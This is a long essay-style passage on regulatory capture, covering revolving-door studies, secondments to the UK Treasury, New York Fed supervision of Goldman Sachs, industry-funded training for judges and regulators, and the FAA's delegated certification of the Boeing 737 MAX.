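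*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, separates three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the difficulties homes have in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted the other two attitudes, but having worked there did not. Inspectors may have hoped to join the industry because they already liked it. These results are about attitudes, and an inspector who sympathises with a home's manager can still write down every fault.

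Senior federal regulators who have moved between sectors seem to be stricter than those who haven't. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that they issued more enforcement actions. They were also responsible for more rules, and more complex ones, so part of the difference may be that their jobs gave them more to enforce.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that favours are easier to grant in some jobs than in others. A supervisor must approve each of a junior patent examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp, and a weak patent rarely causes a scandal. An SEC lawyer works on public cases that colleagues and sometimes reporters are watching, so leniency would be harder to hide once a case had begun.

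Future employers also differ in whether they gain from lenient regulators. A patent law firm wants its applications granted, but a law firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits from strict enforcement, which brings it clients and makes former SEC lawyers more valuable. The SEC results therefore may not apply to an inspector whose next employer could be the company under inspection. The patent study may be a better guide there, though the future employer in that study was usually the applicant's law firm, not the applicant.

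The studies also measure leniency differently. An official can be strict on average and still favour one firm. Suppose colleagues approve 65 per cent of applications, while one official approves 80 per cent of those from the firm they hope to join and 60 per cent of the rest. If that firm sends in a tenth of the applications, the official approves 62 per cent overall and looks stricter than colleagues. Lucca and colleagues looked at flows of staff across whole agencies, and deHaan and colleagues mostly at lawyers' average results, so both could easily miss such favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect it because they knew how each examiner had treated each firm.

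The evidence doesn't support a general claim that the revolving door makes regulators either lenient or strict. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) takes much the same view and reports effects that vary between agencies. The danger seems greatest when one person makes decisions, with little review, about a firm that would benefit from leniency and may later hire that person.

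### What this means for people on loan

Nearly all of this research is about permanent moves. It can suggest what to expect from secondments, but it doesn't test them.

In some ways a secondment should be riskier. An engineer on loan knows who the next employer will be, which a patent examiner can only guess. The engineer also has less time to become attached to the regulator. The former Deloitte accountants' bias faded over several years at the SEC, but a secondment will often end before then.

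A regulator knows which firm a seconded engineer comes from, so managers can keep the engineer off that firm's cases. The patent office couldn't have done this for its examiners, because nobody knew in advance which firms would hire them. The precaution is less useful in an industry with only a few firms, since an engineer kept away from one company's product would still work on its main competitors' products.

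### Tax advisers lent to the British Treasury

The best evidence about secondments themselves comes from a British parliamentary inquiry, and it is mostly argument. Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the Big Four accountancy firms, had lent staff to the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, to advise on tax law, while also advising companies and rich individuals on how to pay less tax. UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013; HMRC is the British tax authority) reports that the firms earned £2 billion a year from tax work in Britain and employed nearly 9,000 people to do it.

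In April 2013 the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said the relationship between tax advisers and the government was too close. It wanted to ban firms that advise on tax avoidance from working with or for the government. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, argued that advisers who had helped to write a law went back to their firms knowing where its loopholes were. "The poacher, turned gamekeeper for a time, returns to poaching," she said, as quoted in Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*.

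None of the studies of permanent moves tests for this kind of harm. An adviser could do honest, excellent work at the Treasury and later cost the public money by using what they learned there, so checking their work during the secondment wouldn't reveal the problem.

According to Regfollower, the committee gave the example of an accountancy firm whose marketing material mentioned that its staff had been seconded to the government to advise on new laws. These included the rules on controlled foreign companies, which decide when Britain can tax the profits of a British company's foreign subsidiaries. The firm evidently thought clients would value this experience, but the material doesn't show that anyone had passed on confidential information or found a loophole during a secondment.

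The Treasury and HMRC rejected the criticism. David Gauke, the minister responsible for tax, called the warning "absurd" and defended the use of Big Four experts, according to The Independent's *Tax avoidance*. In Tax Journal's *Secondments benefit taxpayer say tax bodies* (2013), the president of the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, denied that people on secondment gained any special inside knowledge and said large firms had a genuine interest in effective tax law. The association for senior HMRC staff saw no evidence of impropriety. Taxation's *The Public Accounts Committee is wrong about the loaning of tax advisers* (2013) argued that both sides benefit and that HMRC needs wide commercial knowledge.

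Most of these defenders had an interest in keeping the arrangement, though the HMRC staff probably had less to gain than the firms. The claim that an adviser learns nothing special is hard to reconcile with the marketing material. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that both sides benefit, unless the firm gains only prestige or general experience.

Neither side had the evidence to settle the matter, such as a comparison between the tax that the firms' clients avoided under laws the firms' staff had helped to write and the tax they avoided under other laws. The committee returned to the large accountancy firms in February 2015, criticising tax arrangements that PwC had promoted in Luxembourg (UK Parliament's *Tax avoidance* (2015)).

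The committee also considered HMRC badly outmatched by the firms. This complicates its case for a ban, which would have taken expertise away from a government already short of it. The government could have hired more experts of its own instead, but it would have had to compete with the Big Four for them.

### Examiners stationed inside banks

A regulator can place its own staff inside a firm instead of borrowing staff from industry. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the American central bank, does this at the largest banks it supervises, and AI companies have begun to admit outside assessors under somewhat similar arrangements. A supervised bank doesn't pay the Fed's examiners or decide their promotions, but the examiners see its staff every day.

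In 1997 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a former banker who taught finance at Columbia University, how to improve its examinations. Beim recommended monitoring banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination, and spending more time understanding their businesses. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to investigate why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could ask anyone anything, on condition that his report stayed secret. A commission investigating the crisis published the report two years later, and hardly anyone noticed, according to ProPublica.

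Beim interviewed dozens of employees and found that many supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Managers insisted on consensus, which weakened the examiners' findings. Staff had noticed risks building before the crisis and given long presentations about them, but the meetings ended without anyone deciding to act. Specialists complained that the "relationship managers" stationed at the banks controlled who could get in. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

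Beim attributed some of the deference to people's wish to get along with those they see every day. But much of what he described, such as fear of the boss and excessive vetting, could happen in an agency whose staff never work inside banks. His report shows that stationing examiners inside banks didn't produce forceful supervision, but we can't tell from it whether supervisors would have done better from their own offices, where they would probably have known less.

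The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011. According to a statement by the New York Fed (2014), it put a team of 12 to 40 people on each large firm and regularly moved staff between posts. Specialists who used to visit the banks when needed now worked there permanently. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years in compliance (making sure that a bank follows the rules). She joined the team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011, and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012. While there, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica later reported on the recordings.

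Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman took temporary charge of shares belonging to the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander look better able to absorb losses. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to press Goldman about it. The New York Fed's chief lawyer restrained him to keep the institution from claiming powers it lacked. After a meeting with Goldman, one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage it from disclosing such deals in future. The law required Goldman to hand over any information the New York Fed asked for, but people who rely on such access every day can apparently come to see it as a favour.

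The larger dispute was about conflicts of interest, such as when a bank advises both sides of a deal. Segarra examined Goldman for almost seven months and concluded that it lacked the firm-wide conflicts policy that the Federal Reserve's guidance required. Specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her. A colleague on the Goldman team then pointed out that the bank's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva spent a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade her to say that Goldman had a policy but needed to improve it greatly. She refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings, and Silva fired her a week later.

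The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra purely because of her performance. It noted that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. It said senior staff had taken her concerns seriously but the facts didn't support her. Goldman said she was "just plain wrong" about its policies. Segarra sued, and a judge dismissed the case because the facts didn't fit the law she had relied on, without deciding who was right about Goldman. Two compliance experts who spoke to ProPublica anonymously agreed with her that the code of conduct fell short of the guidance.

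Dudley later told the Senate that a committee including senior Federal Reserve officials had reviewed and overturned Segarra's finding on Goldman, according to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman*. The Federal Reserve may have been protecting Goldman or correcting an inexperienced examiner. Dudley said the committee compared practices across banks to raise standards, which is a legitimate reason to review a finding. The recordings make it harder to accept that as the full explanation, since Silva pressed Segarra to change her conclusion before she had submitted it.

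The people involved don't fit the usual picture of the revolving door. Segarra came from the industry, and Goldman said she had applied to work at the bank three times, yet she took the hardest line. Silva had worked at the New York Fed since 1992. He told his team that his thinking was still influenced by memories of the 2008 crisis, when he had been sick with fear that the financial system would collapse. The recordings give little reason to think that the New York Fed was cautious with Goldman because its staff hoped for jobs there.

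## Training that industry pays for

Officials can learn from an industry by taking its courses, without going to work in it. The people who best understand a new product usually work for the company that made it, and a regulator often has no budget for other teachers. For example, an inspector who has to judge whether pilots can handle a new airliner needs to know the aircraft, and at first only the manufacturer may have one. At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, industry delivered nearly half of safety inspectors' technical training in 2004, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005). Only about half of the inspectors thought they had the technical knowledge their jobs required, so many would probably have welcomed more training.

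Some of this training explains how a product works or is made, such as how a factory keeps an injectable drug sterile. Other courses teach officials how to think about regulation, such as when a rule is worth its cost. An inspector who is taught something false about a valve may discover the error by opening one, but a method of weighing costs and benefits is harder to check and can influence every later decision. Researchers know much more about the effects of the second kind of training, mainly from studying a course for judges.

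### Economics lessons for federal judges

In 1982 Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, and 18 other federal judges attended a two-week economics seminar at an island resort near Miami (Guo, 2022, *How economics retreats made a strong impression on federal judges*). Henry Manne, a legal scholar who wanted courts to use more economics, had started the seminars in 1976. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), the main study of the programme.

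The organisers paid all expenses and invited the judges' families, but the work was hard. One early class met six days a week, sometimes until ten at night. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, both Nobel laureates.

Much of the money came from pro-business foundations and corporations, including Exxon, Ford and Pfizer. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, in letters that emphasized antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. All eleven paid. The Washington Post pointed out in 1980 that the corporate donors almost always had a case before some federal judge. Manne accepted judges in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges his donors wanted to reach.

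He invited both liberal and conservative economists, but the liberals had less influence on the course. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that they were "cabined by topics far from familiar to them". Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and the labour economist Orley Ashenfelter about how weather affects wine prices. The conservatives spoke more directly about policy. Armen Alchian told one class that he would refuse to release a magic capsule that cleaned all the air in Los Angeles, because poor Black residents would then pay $20 a month more in rent.

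### Separating the course from the choice to attend

Judges who sign up for economics lessons may already like free markets, so comparing them with judges who never attended could exaggerate the effect of the course. Ash and colleagues therefore studied only judges who attended at some point. They compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with how decisions changed among judges on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court should have had similar cases in any given year.

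The method works only if the timing of judges' attendance was unrelated to changes already under way in their views. Chance seems to have influenced the timing, because from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for another session. Suppose two judges on the same court apply a week apart and only the first gets a place. Until the second attends, any new difference between their decisions is a reasonable estimate of the course's effect. Judges appointed by Republicans were slightly more likely to attend than those appointed by Democrats, but party didn't predict the year they went.

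After the course, appeals judges wrote more like economists. Ash and colleagues used software to score how close each opinion's wording was in meaning to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and by nearly half of one before 1987, when the ideas were newer. The judges didn't use more statistical language, so they seem to have picked up economic concepts but not quantitative methods.

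Judges who had attended also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One of them, Grady Jolly, said the course gave him a rational structure for his decisions. In 1993 he rejected the EPA's plan to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater had been contaminated, calling it "arbitrary and capricious". Nobody can tell whether he would have ruled differently without the course, which is why the study needed thousands of votes.

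In the trial courts, judges who had attended the seminars became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Their sentences also appear to have been about 20 per cent longer, though this estimate is less reliable. The seminars didn't emphasise criminal law, but economists of the time argued that severe punishment could deter crime even when few offenders were caught. The increase was smaller, and not statistically significant, for drug crimes, which fits the teaching, since Friedman always began by arguing that recreational drugs should be legal. The corporate donors had no obvious interest in longer prison terms, so the judges seem to have been applying ideas from the seminars rather than serving the donors.

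### How far to trust the results

One weakness of the finding about regulatory agencies is that judges' votes seem to have been moving against the agencies in the three years before the judges took the course, so some may have enrolled because their views were already changing. In several other versions of the analysis, this earlier movement disappears and the jump after the course remains. But the jump disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The method also can't measure long-term effects, because the judges who serve as the comparison group soon take the course themselves.

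Manne had sold the seminars to companies as a way to influence antitrust, but the evidence is weakest for that effect. In a 2022 draft, Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among their main findings. They dropped it from the later summary and now call the results mixed, because they had only about 100 suitable cases. They also leave unresolved whether the donors got a return on their money.

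Ash and colleagues calculate that the seminars could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. This figure is too uncertain to rely on because it is based on an estimate that the seminars made conservative votes in economic cases 5 percentage points more likely. The standard error of that estimate is 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

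Some of the effect may have come from things other than the lectures. The organisers often sent judges further reading and invited them to later events, and judges appointed by Republicans also became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. No comparable group of judges took the same course at public expense, so the study can't show whether corporate money made any difference beyond paying for the teaching.

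Ash and colleagues think judges would have seen through an obvious sales pitch, but found economists with academic reputations to protect more convincing. This resembles the influence of status in Kwak's account of cultural capture. Robert Carter, a district judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists held "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but said the course had taught him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain.

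### From judges to regulators

Federal judges have their jobs for life, so few would have been hoping for work with a donor. The study is some evidence that a course can change the decisions of people who have nothing to gain from changing them, and this probably applies to regulators too.

The training may affect regulators more or less than it affects judges. The effect could be smaller because a competition authority employs economists who already have their own views, whereas a judge hears all kinds of cases and may know little economics. Officials also have superiors who can overrule them. But the effect could be larger because regulators may hope to work for the companies they oversee, and they can drop a case before the public hears of it.

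American public utility commissions decide how much profit gas and electricity companies may earn on their shareholders' investment. In *The Utility of Finance*, Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) found that the commissions generally allowed far more than standard financial theory would suggest. Many commissioners and their staff had attended a week-long summer workshop run by a centre at the University of Colorado's law school. In 2008 the centre added a day on finance, which made it possible to compare commissions that had received this training with those that had attended only earlier workshops.

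Commissions that had taken the finance lesson later allowed returns up to half a percentage point lower. For a utility with $1 billion of shareholders' money, that would save customers up to $5 million a year. The evidence is tentative because the paper is a preliminary draft, Talley taught the finance lesson himself, and in the comparison among workshop participants the reduction was statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the utilities. Still, the evidence suggests that teaching officials how to think about regulation can also make them tougher on companies.

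### The Global Antitrust Institute

Manne's centre later moved to George Mason University in Virginia, whose law school now also houses the Global Antitrust Institute. The institute teaches economics to foreign judges and to officials who enforce competition law. In 2019 it took 30 officials from 12 countries, including Australia, Brazil, China and Japan, to a beachfront hotel in California for a week. It paid most of the cost, which included $110 steak dinners, according to a New York Times investigation that appears in Regtech Africa's *Big Tech Funds a Think Tank Pushing for Fewer Rules*.

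Google, Amazon and Qualcomm helped fund the Global Antitrust Institute while some of the participants' agencies were investigating the companies. The Times used open-records laws to obtain emails and other documents, including donation cheques from Google and Amazon for hundreds of thousands of dollars (quoted in Super Punch, *George Mason University’s Global Antitrust Institute is bankrolled in large part*, 2020). Critics and some past participants told the Times that the sessions' clear message was that governments should mostly leave markets alone.

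The Global Antitrust Institute describes its purpose as promoting "sound economic analysis" in competition enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *The Global Antitrust Institute names new director of economic education*. *Economics Institute for Competition Enforcement Officials*, the web page for its five-day course, lists former leaders of both federal antitrust agencies and a former chief economist of one of them as teachers. A small competition authority might struggle to hire such people even for a day.

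Its defenders also have some evidence that economics training helps. A 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges who had taken courses in law and economics. Wright later helped lead the institute. Fewer appeals may mean better decisions, but they could also mean the losing side saw less hope of winning.

Good teachers and mainstream economics don't fully answer the objection to industry funding, because Manne's seminars had both and still appear to have moved judges in one direction. The institute's donors are also more closely tied to its students' work. Manne had more than a hundred corporate donors from many industries, whereas a few technology companies pay for much of the institute's teaching. Some of the students' agencies have open cases against those companies. But no one has measured whether officials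 became more lenient after taking the institute's courses, and the weak antitrust results from Manne's seminars give little basis for guessing.

The institute resumed its course for officials in December 2022 after a two-year break. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) found that nearly 60 American federal judges had attended the law school's antitrust seminars in recent years, in places such as Hawaii, Florence and Madrid. Many of those judges were overseeing major antitrust cases.

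### Learning how the product works

The FDA is fairly cautious in how it learns from drug companies. Its *Office of Pharmaceutical Quality Experiential Learning Site Visit Program* (2024) lets groups of up to about 15 staff spend a day or two at a plant to watch how a company makes and tests its drugs. The FDA covers all the travel and doesn't pay the company. The company proposes an agenda, and the FDA can ask for changes. The visits don't replace or supplement inspections, according to PharmTech's *Drug Companies Encouraged by FDA to Participate in FY 2025 Site Visitation* (2024).

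The FDA has a similar scheme for the project managers who coordinate its drug reviews. RAPS's *Novartis signs up for regulatory training program* reports that the Swiss company Novartis offered them tours of its toxicology laboratories and a cell therapy plant in New Jersey.

Companies volunteer to host the tours, and the FDA considers their compliance records when choosing among them, so its staff mostly see good factories on days the company has prepared for. Staff can learn how a new manufacturing process works this way, but they learn little about what goes wrong at other factories. The FDA also wants its staff to learn about the "challenges" that companies face, so they may pick up a little of the industry's outlook on the tours.

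The FAA's rules were looser when GAO examined them in 2005. The agency paid for most of the training it got from industry, but between 2002 and 2004 it obtained about 17 per cent in exchange for in-kind services, such as delegating authority to conduct inspections. This saved the FAA money, but the agency gave up some of its own checks in return for its inspectors' training.

The FAA had written agreements with the companies that trained its inspectors, but some of the agreements didn't state that the FAA kept its full power to oversee the companies and enforce the rules. Inspectors also took free courses outside these agreements. An official in one region identified 57 cases over five years in which aircraft manufacturers or operators had trained inspectors for free. Local managers decided whether to ask a lawyer about such offers. GAO recommended that the FAA make sure that accepting training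 didn't limit its enforcement powers or create a conflict of interest.

GAO couldn't establish how much any of this training improved safety, because the FAA had done little to measure its effect on inspectors' work. FAA officials doubted that inspectors needed much more of it. They said the agency hired people who already knew aircraft well, and that its newer inspection methods depended more on analysing data to find risks.

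Even when a regulator needs a company's equipment, it can do the teaching itself. For a new large aircraft, the FAA usually sets up a board that decides what pilots must learn and gives the first training to both the manufacturer's pilots and the FAA's own inspectors, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board (FSB)*. An older FAA circular, *AC 120-53A*, says that industry provides the support the board needs, presumably including the aircraft.

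## Aircraft certification: the manufacturer's employees as inspectors

Aircraft manufacturers help train the FAA's inspectors, and they also employ many of the people who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether a new aircraft meets the safety rules. This practice, called delegated certification, lets the FAA use engineers who know an aircraft better than most outsiders could, but Boeing pays most of the people who check its designs. The practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

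The FAA issues three main kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a company to build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft is safe to fly. Manufacturers' employees do some of the work for all three.

### From individual engineers to company units

The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years, and has done so more as aircraft have become more complex. It used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives. Some worked for manufacturers and others as independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work.

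In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took four years to become fully operational. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's report on its investigation into the crashes, the FAA now authorises a company, which runs a unit of its own employees who make decisions for the FAA. An experienced company such as Boeing could choose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. The official title of these employees has changed several times, so this section calls them all "designees".

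Boeing's managers and advisers also became intermediaries between the designees and the FAA's engineers. As a result, the FAA handled fewer enquiries, but the designees lost much of their direct contact with the agency they represented. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought that check had disappeared.

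### One finding of compliance

Suppose a rule requires a flight-control system to stay safe when one of its parts fails. Boeing first writes a certification plan, which lists the rules that apply and how it will prove that the aircraft meets each one. For this rule it might propose a safety analysis and some simulator sessions. The FAA decides whether to accept the plan, unless it has also delegated that decision to Boeing's own unit.

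Boeing's engineers then carry out the analysis and the tests. Official flight tests can start only after the FAA authorises them, and FAA pilots may take part. When the evidence is complete, a designee signs a finding that it satisfies the rule, unless the FAA has kept the item for itself, in which case an FAA engineer signs. The FAA should then review the designees' work, looking hardest at the riskiest items, before it issues the type certificate.

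In principle, the company shows that a design complies and the FAA finds that it does. When the FAA delegates that finding, Boeing pays both the employees who show compliance and the designee who signs off on it, and it also supervises the designee. FDA reviewers' salaries come largely from drug companies' fees, but a drug company can't decide whether a reviewer gets a raise.

The FAA can remove a designee who does the job badly, but it rarely does so. In one case, an engineer remained a designee for more than three years after the agency first became concerned about the engineer's work.

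The FAA intended to delegate the certification of low-risk, well-understood designs and to keep for itself anything novel or critical to safety. To decide what to delegate, its engineers have to know which parts of an aircraft are novel, and they learn much of this from the manufacturer.

### How much Boeing checked itself

In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general cited in the House report. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 activities to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approving the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. A routine check and a judgment about flight controls each count as one activity, so the kind of work the FAA delegated matters more than the total.

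After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff (the inspector general counted 42), while Boeing had about 1,500 designees. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. There were about sixty designees for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

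The review found that the FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans itself, and later more. This didn't seem to be common practice with other companies. The FAA also initially kept responsibility for the safety documents for the flight-control software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too.

People inside the government had warned about this kind of oversight. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough method to estimate how many staff it needed to oversee company units, and that its inspectors often reported paperwork errors rather than serious hazards. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers wrote that the office was focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs. They opposed a plan to rely more on audits after designees had made their findings, because these would probably miss unsafe features. The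 unions had an interest in keeping FAA jobs, but the approval of the 737 MAX a month later supported their warning.

### What the software did

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

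On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. Crew reporting also failed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew from the airline had encountered the same fault and cut power to the tail surface, but the captain didn't record this in the maintenance log.

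Boeing expected pilots to recognise such a malfunction and correct it. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Several designees knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no sign that any of them did.

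### What Boeing told the FAA

According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, a system the 737 already had, and a designee agreed.

Boeing's lawyer gave the committee a different account in 2020, writing that the team had reviewed the matter and decided to keep calling the system MCAS. The committee replied that the letter left out half of the decision, because according to the record, Boeing would use that name internally and refer to speed trim externally.

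In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The office that oversaw Boeing didn't know either, because the company hadn't updated the certification plans. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

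The FAA was partly to blame for its own ignorance. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell the other offices. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) recounts the international review's conclusion that the FAA couldn't properly assess Boeing's work on MCAS because it knew too little about the system and had "limited involvement".

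Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA rules. The committee answered that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, did acknowledge in 2019 that MCAS should have been classified as critical to safety, which would have brought it closer scrutiny.

### Designees who noticed, and the pressure on them

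Boeing's designees did notice some of the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a designee questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble when it did. Boeing's engineers considered the second question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The committee found that neither concern reached the FAA. When the FAA (2021) later reviewed the aircraft, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

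Delegation had put knowledgeable people where they could notice problems, and some of them asked the right questions, but they asked colleagues at Boeing, who had reasons to accept a reassuring answer. The international review found that Boeing's procedures allowed designees to contact the FAA's office only for technical clarification, which discouraged them from sharing concerns.

In another case, which is harder to excuse, a designee knew that a required alert didn't work on most 737 MAXs but didn't tell the FAA. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, and because it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and kept delivering the aircraft.

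In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme said they had known about the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem. Boeing was hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. One of them called it an "excitement generator", but admitted it also reminded staff of the schedule.

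Some FAA employees also felt outmatched. In a survey the agency commissioned in 2019, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Among respondents from the FAA's certification service, 56 per cent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But the committee also documented FAA managers overruling their own specialists and siding with Boeing on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

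### Dependence without fees

The FAA gets most of its money from taxes, largely on air travel, and doesn't charge Boeing for certifying an airliner. Fear of losing a fee-payer, which may have influenced the Office of Thrift Supervision, therefore can't explain the FAA's failure. The agency had too few engineers to follow the design closely, so it relied for knowledge on Boeing, which had reasons to make MCAS sound routine. This is close to what McCarty predicts for an agency with little capacity in a complex industry.

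In the committee's report, its Democratic staff blame "regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence is mixed. The 2013 minutes show an intention to limit scrutiny, but withholding information from an agency isn't the same as changing its policy. The growth of delegation is more relevant. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process, the FAA set up an advisory group co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who advised on the company's designee programme. The FAA expanded delegation partly on the group's recommendations. The industry therefore had a hand in the change, though Congress had asked for its involvement and some people sincerely believed that delegation made flying safer.

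Bringing work back into the FAA may not be enough to make the agency independent. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the FAA's process for deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. The FAA objected that some of the report's allegations were unsubstantiated.

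### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to the safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent over the two decades before the Lion Air crash, and only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. Delegation was evidently compatible with very safe flying, but the record also reflects better training, maintenance and air traffic control. It is weaker evidence about company units, because many of the aircraft in service dated from the time of individual designees.

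Replacing the designees would also be expensive. If each replacement worked full-time and cost the FAA $200,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), replacing the 1,500 designees at Boeing alone would cost $300 million a year. The replacements would lack the designees' knowledge of the aircraft and would probably have to learn it from Boeing. Some of the engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were also new and had little certification experience.

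The European Union's aviation regulator also delegates. It approves companies such as Airbus as design organisations, whose engineers verify that designs comply. The regulator chooses which parts to examine based on risk. The engineers act for the company and don't formally represent the regulator, which may make it clearer whose interests they serve. But the regulator still relies heavily on the company's work and also charges it fees.

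No one seems to have compared similar aircraft certified with more and with less delegation. The 737 MAX shows that delegation can fail badly when the FAA doesn't understand what it is delegating, but not whether the FAA would do better if it delegated much less.

### The repairs

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve new members of a company's unit and assign them advisers from its staff. Company supervisors who interfere with a designee's work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature.

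These rules would have covered much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on the FAA's ability to use what it learns. In February 2021 the inspector general said that much work remained (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general doubted that the agency could reliably spot the next serious hazard in Boeing's unit and made 14 recommendations. The FAA agreed to all of them.

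The act also ordered an expert panel to examine company units. By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had reorganised how its designees were managed. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a summary of the findings, reports that the change reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still punish a designee through salary or the rankings that determine who is sent home without pay when work is short.

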